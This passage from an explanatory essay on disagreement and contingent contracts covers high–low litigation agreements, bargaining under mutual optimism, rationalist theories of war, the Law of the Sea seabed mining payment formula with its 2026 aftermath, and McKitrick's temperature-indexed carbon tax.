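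Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2012) take another route, which Gilboa and colleagues describe. On one of their criteria, an outsider adds up everybody's utility with chosen weights and approves a change only if the total rises under each party's beliefs, and therefore under every mixture of them. In the opening bargain the price cancels out of an equally weighted total, which leaves p times the difference between what stopping is worth and what it costs. For every p from 5% to 60% this is positive when stopping is worth 150 and negative when it is worth 50. Assuming that B keeps its promise, the tests compare as follows at a price of 10:

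| Test | Stopping worth 150 to A | Stopping worth 50 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Each party gains by its own beliefs | Pass | Pass |
| No-betting Pareto | Pass | Fail |
| Every party gains by every party's beliefs (Gayer and colleagues) | Fail | Fail |
| Equally weighted total rises under all their beliefs (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong) | Pass | Fail |

This last test requires the outsider to choose weights. A change that made one party worse off could also pass, because the test depends only on the total.

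The no-betting test allows a wider range of beliefs than Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's approach. Gilboa and colleagues accept any shared probability, even one outside the range of the parties' own views, because if some of the parties must be wrong, all of them may be. In one of their examples, Abigail is certain of one outcome and Bart of another, and each invests because of it. A third outcome, which both rule out, would reward them both, so the deal passes if that outcome is given enough weight. They concede that this creates a loophole, since any bet that both parties want could pass if someone added an imaginary outcome in which the agreement brings everyone eternal bliss. The test therefore depends on the list of possible outcomes, which people may well dispute when the danger is unprecedented.

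Gayer and colleagues show that two successive changes can each pass the test while the combined change fails it, because a different shared belief supports each step. They also prove, however, that no series of approved exchanges can add up to a pure bet if each one only redistributes what the parties already have.

Adopting the same range of estimates does not always help either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians who both think the chance of a certain state of the world is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and it would give Bob −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good, because Ann expects to gain 10 if the chance is 80% and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20%. But the reform leaves them worse off by a total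 of 40 in either state. Their agreement is as spurious as the duellists', even though their stated beliefs are identical.

### Whose judgement counts

A more basic reply is that people are entitled to act on their own judgement. If Ann and Bill know that they disagree about oil and want to bet, it isn't clear why anyone should object, or why their beliefs should deserve less respect than their taste in fruit. There may also be no fact for them to be wrong about. On one reading of Leonard Savage's theory of choice, probabilities only describe what people choose and have no meaning of their own. Gilboa and colleagues call that view logically coherent and accept that their test would be useless if it were true. They answer that people argue about probabilities, consult experts on them and call some unreasonable, but rarely treat tastes this way.

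The reply from personal judgement is strongest when the people who hold the beliefs also bear the losses. Caplan and Yudkowsky risked their own money, and the duellists risked mainly their own lives. Gilboa and colleagues find the reply much less convincing for a pension fund that bets its members' savings on an optimistic forecast the members never made. A government that signs a treaty, or a company whose activity endangers its neighbours, is closer to the pension fund. Its officials make the forecast, and most of the people who will be harmed if it is wrong had no part in making it.

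## Litigants who each expect to win

In the bargains so far, disagreement led to terms that both sides liked, but in a lawsuit it can prevent any agreement. Suppose a plaintiff gives herself an 80% chance of winning 100, the defendant gives her 30%, and a trial would cost each of them 10. She expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a trial and won't settle for less. He expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40 and won't pay more. No settlement meets both participation constraints, so they go to trial and spend a total of 20.

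The economist Muhamet Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives the general condition. Two litigants who care only about expected money cannot settle when

p_P − p_D > (c_P + c_D) / J

where p_P and p_D are the chances that the plaintiff and the defendant give to her winning, c_P and c_D are their costs, and J is the award. Here the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2. She gives herself 80% and he gives himself 70%, which adds up to 150%. This is mutual optimism, a state in which each side rates its own chances so highly that their expectations cannot both be right. Disagreement helped A and B because the party that had to act thought it would probably never need to. It hurts the litigants because a settlement asks each of them to give up a trial that looks like a good bet.

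Andreoni and Madoff, whose work Yildiz describes, found in theory and in experiments that all-or-nothing judgments magnify litigants' optimism. Suppose the evidence will leave the judge either 60% or 40% convinced that the defendant is liable. The plaintiff gives the first result an 80% chance and the defendant gives it 30%. If the judge awards 100 when he is more than half convinced and nothing otherwise, the plaintiff expects an award of 80 and the defendant expects 30, as in the original example. If the judge instead awards 60 or 40, in proportion to how convinced he is, the plaintiff expects 56 and the defendant expects 46. They can then settle for anything between 46 and 56.

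Some of this optimism seems to come from taking a side. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott 2019), a study of bets between litigants, cites a laboratory experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues that randomly assigned people to play plaintiff or defendant. The players' assessments favoured their own side, and this bias was associated with failure to settle. Because the roles were assigned at random, private knowledge of the case cannot explain the difference. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the bias either, since another study found long-serving litigators as overconfident as their junior colleagues.

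### A floor and a ceiling

Litigants who cannot agree on a settlement can still sign a high–low agreement, which sets a floor and a ceiling on damages before the verdict. The trial goes ahead, but the defendant pays at least the floor even if he wins, and at most the ceiling however much the jury awards. In one medical malpractice case that Spier and Prescott describe, a jury awarded $30 million but the plaintiff received $5.3 million, because she or her lawyers had signed such an agreement.

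Other contracts of this kind split the award or make the payment depend on how much fault the jury assigns. In a car accident case, a 75%/25% split agreed in advance reduced an award of $125,000 to just under $94,000. In another lawsuit, the defendant was to pay $6,000 if the jury found her less than 50% at fault, $11,250 if it found her exactly 50% at fault, and $22,500 if it found her more than 51% at fault.

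Suppose the two litigants agree on a floor of 10 and a ceiling of 90. After costs, she now expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 − 10 = 64, which is 6 less than before. He expects to lose 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 + 10 = 44, which is 4 more. The agreement slightly shrinks a bet that both of them like, so they would sign only if they dislike risk. In return, she no longer risks receiving nothing from him, and he no longer risks paying her the full 100.

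### The ratio of beliefs

Spier and Prescott worked out the best contract for two litigants who dislike risk. Each knows the other's beliefs and does not revise his or her own. Before trial, they can agree to replace the court's award, x, with any payment s(x) that depends on it. The contracts that are Pareto-optimal by the litigants' own beliefs all take the form

s(x) = k + ln( f_P(x) / f_D(x) ) / (a_P + a_D)

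Here f_P(x) and f_D(x) are the probabilities, or probability densities, that the plaintiff and the defendant assign to an award of x. The coefficients a_P and a_D measure how strongly each dislikes risk, and k is a fixed sum they negotiate. The defendant therefore pays more if the plaintiff thought the actual award more likely than the defendant did, and less in the opposite case.

The example has only two possible awards. The ratio of beliefs is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, if she wins and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, if she loses. The gap between ceiling and floor should be the difference between the logarithms of these ratios, about 2.23, divided by the sum of the two coefficients. If each coefficient is 0.014, which describes someone who would swap a 50% chance of 100 for a certain 34, the gap is about 80, consistent with a floor of 10 and a ceiling of 90. If the two agreed about her chances, both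 ratios would be 1 and both logarithms zero, so there would be no gap. The best contract would then be a fixed payment, and they would have no reason to hold a trial.

When awards can take any value and both litigants' beliefs follow bell curves of the same width, the best contract is a fixed payment plus a constant share of the award. The share is

(μ_P − μ_D) / ((a_P + a_D) × σ²)

where μ_P and μ_D are the average awards that the two expect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain they are. Wider disagreement raises the share, and more uncertainty or more dislike of risk lowers it. The share can exceed one. Litigants who disagree strongly and don't much mind risk would choose to multiply the award and gamble on it.

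The formula gives a negative share if the plaintiff expects a smaller award than the defendant does, which means she would receive less money when the court awarded more. Spier and Prescott doubt that anyone should sign such a contract, because each side would gain by sabotaging its own case, like an athlete who bets against his team and throws the game. High–low agreements rarely match the ideal formula, and Spier and Prescott attribute their popularity mostly to their simplicity.

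### How a bet can cause a trial

A contingent contract makes a trial more attractive, so it can lead litigants to go to court when they would otherwise have settled. In one of Spier and Prescott's numerical examples, the plaintiff expects an award of $90,000, the defendant expects $50,000, the standard deviation is $20,000 and each side's coefficient of risk aversion is 0.0001. Without a contract, the risk of a trial is as bad for each of them as losing $20,000. If a trial also costs each side $4,000, the plaintiff would settle for as little as 90,000 − 20,000 − 4,000 = $66,000, and the defendant would pay up to 50,000 + 20,000 + 4,000 = $74,000. They therefore settle for an amount in between, such as $70,000.

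Now let them bet. The best share is one half, so suppose he pays her $35,000 plus half of whatever the court awards. Halving the stakes cuts the burden of risk to a quarter, or $5,000 each. The table gives the value of each option to her and its cost to him, with trial costs and risk included:

| | Settle for $70,000 | Trial with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her, by her beliefs | $70,000 | $71,000 |
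| Cost to him, by his beliefs | $70,000 | $69,000 |
| Value to her, if awards really average $70,000 | $70,000 | $61,000 |
| Cost to him, if awards really average $70,000 | $70,000 | $79,000 |

Both prefer the trial, but together they lose $18,000 by going to court. The loss is the same whatever the true average, because the award only moves money from one to the other. Spier and Prescott judge such outcomes by a single set of true beliefs, as Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong do. By that standard, the contract harms litigants who would otherwise have settled. It helps those who would have gone to court anyway, as long as the share is below one, because it reduces their risk.

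Outside investors push more cases to trial. A litigation funder can buy part of the plaintiff's claim, and an insurer can take over part of the defendant's loss. In the same example, litigants who can contract only with each other go to trial when their combined costs are below $10,000. If they can also deal with investors who expect an award of $80,000, the limit rises to $12,500. The plaintiff then keeps a quarter of the award, and the defendant remains liable for three quarters of it. Their combined burden of risk rises from $10,000 to $12,500, even though the investors are willing to bear any amount of risk, because each litigant uses the investors to adjust the size of a bet. This result depends on strong assumptions, which Spier and Prescott acknowledge, including that litigants can afford any bet they choose.

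### When people write the bet

The model assumes that litigants will find the best contract. Experiments can test whether negotiators even think of a bet. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, argued that people are most likely to write contingent agreements when they treat a negotiation as a shared problem and thoroughly explore ways to build on their differences. They expected concern for the relationship with the other side and accountability for the result to affect this, and predicted fewer bets when one of these pressures outweighed the other.

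The researchers manipulated both pressures in two experiments. In the first, participants negotiated a deal that left room for joint gains, and the researchers measured whether they wrote a contingent agreement and how much the two sides gained together. The second used a written scenario to replicate and extend the results. Both supported the prediction. For instance, a negotiator who cares about the relationship and is accountable to nobody may prefer to smooth over a disagreement about the future rather than bet on it. The experiments concern how people arrive at a bet, so they provide little evidence about whether the loser would pay.

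Another experiment suggests that overconfidence is more likely to prevent agreement when less is at stake. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, overconfident bargainers felt entitled to a larger share whatever the size of the surplus. They made few concessions and often failed to agree when the surplus was small. With a large surplus, they began further apart but conceded until they had a deal.

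Prescott and Spier found high–low agreements in about 80% of more than 2,700 cases from New York State's summary jury trial programme, which offers shortened trials. In claims data from a large national insurer, Prescott and colleagues found that contested claims of above-average risk were four to five times as likely to have such an agreement as those of below-average risk. This fits the idea that litigants use the agreements as insurance.

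The New York cases with high–low agreements were also significantly less likely to settle afterwards, as the model predicts. But Spier and Prescott warn against reading this as cause and effect, because litigants who are already unlikely to settle have more need of such an agreement.

### Why the loser pays

A plaintiff who has just won $30 million has good reason to regret an agreement that limits her to $5.3 million. If the agreement were an unenforceable promise, she could break it and collect the full award. But in a 2018 version of *Contracting on Litigation*, Spier and Prescott describe high–low agreements as binding. The state enforces the agreed ceiling instead of the full verdict, so she would gain nothing by breaking the agreement.

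The verdict also makes a good trigger because both sides can see it and a judge or jury with no stake in the contract decides it. The litigants can influence the verdict through their evidence, but as long as the payment rises with the award, the plaintiff still wants a high award and the defendant a low one, so each limits the other's influence. Litigants often hide the agreement from the judge and jury, apparently because they fear it would bias the decision; for example, a jury that knew of a $5 million ceiling might treat it as a suggested award.

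Enforcement still fails against a defendant without assets, like Schelling's contractor. Insurers, which often stand in for defendants, reduce this problem.

### Optimists who agree at once

The opening lawsuit gives the litigants one chance to settle before a judge decides. Many negotiations last longer and have no judge, and in those, optimism can have the opposite effect. Yildiz showed this in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* with two people dividing a dollar that shrinks while they argue. Each day, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. Making the offer is an advantage, and each is certain that he will make every future offer.

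Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar that loses 30% of its value with each day's delay. If tomorrow is the last day to agree, whoever makes the offer then can take everything that is left, because the other party would get nothing by refusing. Each expects to make that offer, so each wants at least 70 cents today. Their demands add up to $1.40, so they cannot agree today.

Suppose there are three more days after today. By the reasoning above, they would fail to agree on the day before the last, because each would be waiting to take everything. So tomorrow, each will think that refusing an offer means waiting two more days for the whole dollar, which will then be worth 49 cents to them. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer must therefore give the other 49 cents and keep 51. Since 51 cents tomorrow is worth about 36 cents today, each would accept 36 cents now, and they agree at once.

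Yildiz proved more generally that two sides agree immediately if both know they will remain optimistic for long enough. Because each expects to do well in the distant future, each demands a large share to settle in the near future. This leaves little for whoever makes the next offer to gain, so waiting is not worthwhile even for a side that is sure of making it.

The theorem gives little reason to expect the litigants to settle early, because it concerns optimism about shares in a later agreement, and theirs is about a verdict that will replace agreement. A nearby deadline also restores the delay, because the last offer again decides almost everything. Yildiz reports that bargainers in such models may wait until the last moment and lose about half of what they were dividing.

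### Waiting to persuade

Optimists may also delay settling because each expects the evidence to persuade the other side. Yildiz's 2004 paper *Waiting to Persuade* considers two parties who have no private information and hold different beliefs, which they revise as evidence arrives. An optimist who thinks his position is strong must also think that the evidence will probably show it, and that the other side will then change its mind. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff expects the next witness to make the defendant offer more, and the defendant expects the same witness to make her accept less, so both wait.

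Litigants who each expect to win settle when new evidence arrives too slowly to justify the wait. Yildiz puts the possible loss at about 17% of the amount at stake. The delay in the model is foreseeable to everyone from the start, unlike delays caused by secrets, where a quick agreement usually remains possible. Watanabe applied the idea to malpractice insurance cases and found that settlement took 1.7 years longer on average.

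These results imply that negotiators may settle quickly despite a lasting difference in beliefs, but that each side has a reason to hold out if both expect evidence to remove the difference. Farber and Bazerman argued that optimism alone cannot explain why settlement rates are higher when an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when he can choose any figure.

Parties who disagree about a risk could in principle bet on it instead of delaying agreement. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz found that if the parties can reach every efficient division of the risks throughout the negotiation, immediate agreement is always one possible equilibrium. Betting is harder for litigants, because they want to bet on the verdict and have to pay for a trial to get one.

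### Mutual optimism and war

Political scientists have used the same reasoning to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the costs of fighting by agreeing on the likely result. If two states dispute territory worth 100 and war would cost each of them 10, they can find a peaceful division unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had earlier argued that wars usually begin when states disagree about their relative strength.

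Fearon thought this explanation incomplete. He applied the common-prior assumption to states, so leaders who disagree must have different information. Both would gain by sharing it, so a theory of war has to explain why they don't. His answer was that states have reasons to misrepresent what they know. A weak state wants to look strong to get better terms, so nobody believes a strong state that just says it is strong.

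His example was the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians' view, because explaining how it expected to win would have weakened its plan of attack.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay went further in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), arguing that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war if war requires both to prefer it to a settlement. Their proof resembles that of the no-trade theorem. Each state treats its opponent's readiness to fight as evidence against its own chances. Because war destroys value, they cannot both still prefer it once each has taken the other's willingness into account.

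Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that a state usually cannot secure peace by itself, because it can only accept the terms on offer or make an offer that the other side may refuse. In an invented case that illustrates this, a challenger and a defender dispute the territory worth 100, and war again costs each 10. The defender knows whether it is strong or weak, while the challenger thinks there is a 75% chance that the defender is weak. The challenger would win 80% of the time against a weak defender and 40% against a strong one.

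A weak defender expects 20 − 10 = 10 from war and accepts any offer above that. A strong one expects 60 − 10 = 50. If the challenger offers slightly more than 50, it is certain of peace and keeps just under 50. If it offers slightly more than 10, it keeps nearly 90 when the defender is weak and expects 40 − 10 = 30 from war when the defender is strong, an average of about 75. So it makes the low offer, which a strong defender refuses, and they fight. At the time of the offer, the challenger gives itself a 70% chance of winning, and the strong defender gives itself 60%.

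The refusal shows that the defender is strong, so the two sides agree on the odds by the time the armies move. Fey and Ramsay's argument would apply if the challenger could then return with an offer of 50. But a weak defender who expected a second offer would also refuse the first, so a refusal would no longer show that the defender is strong. The dispute is therefore partly about when optimism must exist to count as the cause of a war, and partly about whether states can turn back after an offer fails.

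Both sides of this dispute assume that the states share a prior. If their priors differ, two governments can study the same armies, know each other's estimates and still both expect to win, as the litigants do. Fearon would regard this as a limit on their rationality, but in Morris's view it need not be.

States that disagree in this way could in theory copy the litigants and agree before they fight to limit what the winner can take. But winning a war gives a state the means to take more than the limit allows, and no court can enforce the agreement.

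## Payments for deep seabed mining in the Law of the Sea Convention

In the 1970s, governments disagreed about how profitable seabed mining would be. They could settle their bet more cheaply than the litigants, who needed a trial, because each mine's accounts would show who had been right.

The mines would collect polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Early enthusiasts claimed that nodules worth hundreds of billions of dollars lay beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, treated this part of the seabed as the common heritage of mankind and planned an International Seabed Authority to manage it. Mining companies would pay the Authority, and the delegates had to decide how much.

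James Sebenius, who took part in the talks, gives the main account of this bargain in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984). Many developing countries expected rich mines and wanted a large share of the proceeds, while the companies and their governments warned that returns would be low and risky. Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate, since higher profit forecasts would justify higher payments. The San Francisco Fed described another group of countries that wanted to prevent or delay mining. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reviewed the 1977 and 1978 sessions and thought the talks had little chance of success unless miners got access on reasonable terms, including payments that did not burden them.

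Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the negotiating group on finance. According to his lecture notes, *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, he began with about 140 delegations, moved to about 30 experts and finished with four negotiators. Three of the four came from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan and represented the developing countries. The fourth was American.

### The 1982 formula

The result was Article 13 of Annex III of the 1982 United Nations convention. A company pays $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year until it starts commercial production. Within a year of starting production, it must choose between two ways of paying.

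One option is to pay only a production charge, set at 5% of the market value of the metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. It suited the Soviet Union and other planned economies, whose state enterprises did not calculate profit as Western companies did.

The other option combines a smaller production charge with a share of the profit. The charge is 2% in a first period, which lasts until the company has recovered its development costs with 10% annual interest, and 4% in the second. The Authority's share of the profit rises in bands, as an income tax does:

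| Part of the year's mining profit, as a return on investment in mining | Authority's share, first period | Authority's share, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 35% | 40% |
| From 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 70% |

To calculate its profit, the company deducts its running costs, the production charge and, each year for ten years, a tenth of its initial development costs. Only part of the profit counts as mining profit, because most of the investment might go into ships and a refinery. The fraction that counts is the same as mining's share of the development costs, but it is at least 25% for a company that also transports the nodules and refines mainly cobalt, copper and nickel. If the 4% production charge pushes the company's return below 15% in any year, the charge falls back to 2%.

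### A poor mine and a rich one

Suppose two projects each cost $1 billion to develop and $280 million a year to run. All of the development money is spent in the year before production, a quarter of it on mining. The poor mine's metals sell for $400 million a year and the rich mine's for $700 million.

Under the combined option, the poor mine first pays a charge of 2%, or $8 million. Deducting this charge, running costs and $100 million of development costs leaves $12 million. A quarter of this, $3 million, counts as mining profit, which is a return of 1.2% on the $250 million invested in mining. The Authority takes 35% of the mining profit, or about $1 million, which brings its total receipts to about $9 million.

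The rich mine pays a charge of $14 million, which leaves $306 million, a return of 30.6%. Of that $306 million, $76.5 million counts as mining profit. The Authority takes 35% of the first $25 million of mining profit, 42.5% of the next $25 million and 50% of the remaining $26.5 million. Its share comes to about $33 million, or $47 million with the charge.

The rich mine recovers its costs in its fourth year, so the higher rates apply from the fifth. The poor mine is still in the first period after twenty years. Their payments, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

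| | Poor mine | Rich mine |
|---|---|---|
| Production charge only, years 1–10 | 20 a year | 35 a year |
| Production charge only, years 11–20 | 48 a year | 84 a year |
| **Total over 20 years** | **680** | **1,190** |
| Combined option, years 1–4 | 9 a year | 47 a year |
| Combined option, years 5–10 | 9 a year | 67 a year |
| Combined option, years 11–20 | 18 a year | 84 a year |
| **Total over 20 years** | **271** | **1,427** |

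In the first ten years, the 5% charge would take all of the poor mine's profit of $20 million a year, while the combined option would take less than half. The rich mine sells 1.75 times as much metal as the poor one but pays more than five times as much under the combined option.

### Why optimists and pessimists could both accept

Suppose a company thinks the mine has a 20% chance of being rich and a delegation thinks it has an 80% chance. Ignoring interest, the company expects to pay $782 million under the production charge alone and $502 million under the combined option. The delegation expects the Authority to receive $1,088 million under the first and $1,196 million under the second, so both prefer the combined option. The earn-out appealed to an entrepreneur and a doubtful buyer for the same reason, because their forecasts differed.

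The delegations could also use the high rates to test the company's pessimism, much as A could use a heavy penalty to test B's optimism. A company that really expects a return of 1% gives up little by promising 70% of whatever it earns above 20%.

Taken by itself, the move to the combined option is a pure bet in money terms, so it fails the no-betting test. The Authority gains only if the chance of a rich mine is above about 63%, and the company gains only if the chance is lower. But a company that dislikes risk has another reason to prefer the combined option, because it pays less when the mine does badly. The mining contract as a whole can still pass the test, as the start-up deal did.

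The company's right to choose weakens the bet, because the company chooses once the mine is running, when it knows more about its costs and prices. In this example, a company with the poor mine would choose the combined option, and one with the rich mine would choose the production charge, saving $237 million over twenty years. The Authority would therefore receive the smaller total in both cases. The optimistic delegation would expect about $1,006 million, less than if every company had to pay the production charge. The company with the rich mine would still pay more than four times as much as the one with the poor mine, so the menu as a whole remains a contingent contract, though a less favourable one for the optimists.

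### Who measures the profit

A share of profit is harder to verify than a share of sales. The company keeps the accounts that determine what it owes, and if it also owns the refinery, it can reduce its mining profit by selling the nodules to the refinery at a low price. A tax tied to a physical measurement would avoid this problem.

Article 13 requires the company to value sales to related buyers as if the buyer were independent. The company must give its financial data to accountants whom the Authority accepts, and it can deduct interest only if the Authority finds its borrowing reasonable. Either side can take a dispute to binding commercial arbitration. These rules matter most if the mine turns out to be rich, because a company that expected a poor mine then owes far more than it planned. The production charge gives the Authority some protection, because the Authority can estimate the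 quantity of metal from the content of the nodules and collect a payment even when the company's accounts show no profit.

### The shared cost model

Before negotiators could bet on profits, they had to know how a proposed payment would affect a mine. *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978) supplied the computer model they came to share. J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A user entered assumptions about costs, metal prices and payments, and the program calculated the cash flow and rate of return. Delegates who disagreed about the future price of nickel could therefore still agree on how a payment formula would affect a mine at each price.

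Roger Fisher and William Ury tell the best-known story about the model in their negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. India proposed that companies pay an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed that such a large payment, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. It also showed the Americans, who had relied mostly on information from the companies, that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position.

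Part of the disagreement had therefore come from missing information, which the model could supply. But the model could not predict the price of nickel twenty years ahead, so the delegates still needed a formula that adjusted to the outcome.

The model's origins might have counted against it, because the American government had paid for it and MIT Sea Grant's *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (1978) presented it to a marine industry group. In *The computer as mediator*, a study of four negotiations that used models, Sebenius (1981) argues that a model can mediate if it appears independent and credible. Delegates can use it to test proposals on neutral ground and can change their minds because of a calculation without seeming to give in to an opponent. He adds that this kind of reasoning may be irrelevant where the parties' values or ideologies clash.

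### The American refusal

The Carter administration had negotiated the financial terms, but Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, before the conference ended, and ordered a review of the whole draft. In 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote and voted against the convention. According to Koh's notes, the result was 130 in favour, 4 against and 17 abstentions.

The United States objected mainly to provisions other than the payment formula. The convention limited seabed metal production and gave the United States less say in the Authority's decisions than the administration wanted. A later conference could also amend the mining rules without American consent. Article 5 of the same annex required contractors to sell their technology on commercial terms to the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, if it asked and could not get equivalent technology on the open market. Contractors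 could use another firm's equipment only if that firm made the same commitment.

GAO (1982) reported that mining companies had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in seabed technology but had cut back sharply, mainly because they thought the draft treaty did too little to protect further investment. Critics also disliked the size of the payments.

A sliding payment could not remove these objections. The formula lowers the payment for a company that earns little, but the company must still share its technology. An administration that opposed compulsory transfer on principle would object to it whatever profits it forecast. The formula settled one disagreement, but governments had to accept or reject the convention as a whole, so each government's willingness to join depended on all of its terms. It also depended on who was in office, since the administration that rejected the convention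 was not the one that had bargained over the formula.

### What replaced the formula

Governments reopened the mining provisions in the early 1990s, and in July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement on implementing them (United Nations, 1994). The agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. It also stated that the parts of Article 13 containing the annual fee, the two payment options and all their rates would not apply. The International Seabed Authority (2025) still prints the provisions that do not apply in its consolidated text, in italics, after the articles that remain in force.

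The agreement replaces the formula with a list of principles. ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Financial Terms of Contracts* reproduces the first two. They require payments to be fair to both the contractor and the Authority, with adequate means of checking compliance, and rates to fall within the range for land-based mining of the same or similar minerals. The Authority may still consider a royalty alone or a royalty with a share of profits, but it has to negotiate the rates again. Governments could agree on a standard of fairness in 1994 without settling what miners would pay, which is closer to Sunstein's agreement on an abstraction than to the bargain of 1982.

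The changes led Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom to join the convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. The Heritage Foundation, which opposes joining, argues that a treaty the United States has not joined cannot take away its right to mine the seabed.

### Payment rules and American licences in late 2026

The Authority still has no payment rules in force. It has been drafting regulations for commercial mining since 2014. One draft, hosted by the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, would charge a royalty from the start of commercial production. In a briefing note, the International Seabed Authority (2023) asked a working group to choose among four payment systems and recommend a target for the total tax burden, such as 43%. It also asked about an equalization measure, a levy meant to keep some contractors from gaining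 an advantage through low taxes in their home countries.

The Authority hired MIT again to compare payment systems, as MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* describes, but this time delegates had rival models to choose from. MIT (2019) compared its own model with three others, from the African Group, a Chinese university and the German economics ministry, and listed only its own as available for others to examine. Delegates could read the other models' results and question their builders, but could not enter different assumptions. Being able to do so had made the 1978 model useful to both sides.

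In March 2026 the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to finish the mining rules by the end of the year. Grist quoted an opponent of mining who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. Benefit sharing was still among them after that month's Council session, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The annual session ended in the summer without agreement. By then more than 45 countries supported a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

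The American government is preparing to license mining in international waters under a 1980 law. In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres in the Pacific. Parts of that area overlap with areas where two of the company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority.

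Mathlouthi (2026) writes in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has begun to license commercial mining. On 9 November, however, the company was still waiting for a decision. It expected one by mid-December, but according to Boursorama this would be on certification, a step before the permit itself. Van Dyke, who supports the industry, reported that a NOAA official at a conference that month promised the first commercial permit within twelve months. Conservation groups had sued NOAA in September for certifying an exploration application from the company.

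A company that mines under an American permit alone would have no contract with the Authority and so would owe it no royalty. The negotiators of 1982 had hoped to close off this alternative, which limits what the Authority can charge. The Authority has opened an inquiry into whether the two subsidiaries broke their exploration contracts. The subsidiaries responded with claims before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the Chamber's first contentious case according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

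Mathlouthi argues that a state that leaves the Authority's system still has duties to prevent pollution, because customary law imposes them separately from the bargain over minerals. If he is right, the United States can avoid the payments but not the environmental duties.

In November the American government also leased more than 31 million acres of its own waters off American Samoa for exploration, after a winning bid of $6 million. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) noted that nobody had yet begun commercial seabed mining. So the profit forecasts of the 1970s still can't be checked against the accounts of a real mine.

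## A carbon tax tied to measured temperature

The economist Ross McKitrick has proposed settling a dispute over climate policy by tying a tax on carbon dioxide to the measured temperature of the atmosphere. Governments would start with a low tax and let the rate follow the temperature. Sceptics could accept this because they expect little warming and therefore a low tax, while people who expect rapid warming could accept it because they expect the tax to climb. Satellites measure the temperature every month, whereas the seabed payments depended on mining profits that nobody has yet been able to observe.

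McKitrick, a professor at the University of Guelph in Canada, is a sceptic himself, so he was a likely party to the bargain he designed. In the original proposal, *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (2007), he writes that the ideal policy is a carbon tax and "the optimal rate is zero", and that he likes his scheme partly because he thinks the rate would end up at zero. He restated the idea in 2013 in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank critical of mainstream climate policy, published that essay while he sat on its academic advisory council. He was also a senior fellow of the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada.

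### The formula

McKitrick called his scheme the T3 tax, after the tropical tropospheric temperature. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and he uses the part of it between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south. Two teams turn satellite readings into temperatures for this region, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one at a Californian company, Remote Sensing Systems (RSS). Each publishes an anomaly, which is the difference from the average over a base period, here 1979 to 1998. The rate per tonne, in US dollars, is

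tax = 20 × three-year average of (UAH anomaly + RSS anomaly) / 2

In May 2007 the three-year averages were 0.18°C and 0.29°C. Their mean, 0.235°C, gives a tax of $4.70. McKitrick notes that this was close to the median estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide in a 2005 survey by the economist Richard Tol. Governments would recalculate the rate every year, return the revenue through cuts in other taxes and set no cap on emissions. If temperatures fell below the base, the tax would become a subsidy.

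The original text sets the tax per tonne of "carbon equivalent", while the newspaper version that Econlib quotes sets it per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if "carbon equivalent" means carbon alone, the tax is only $1.28 per tonne of carbon dioxide. McKitrick probably meant carbon dioxide, since his own projections use that unit, but a statute would have to specify it.

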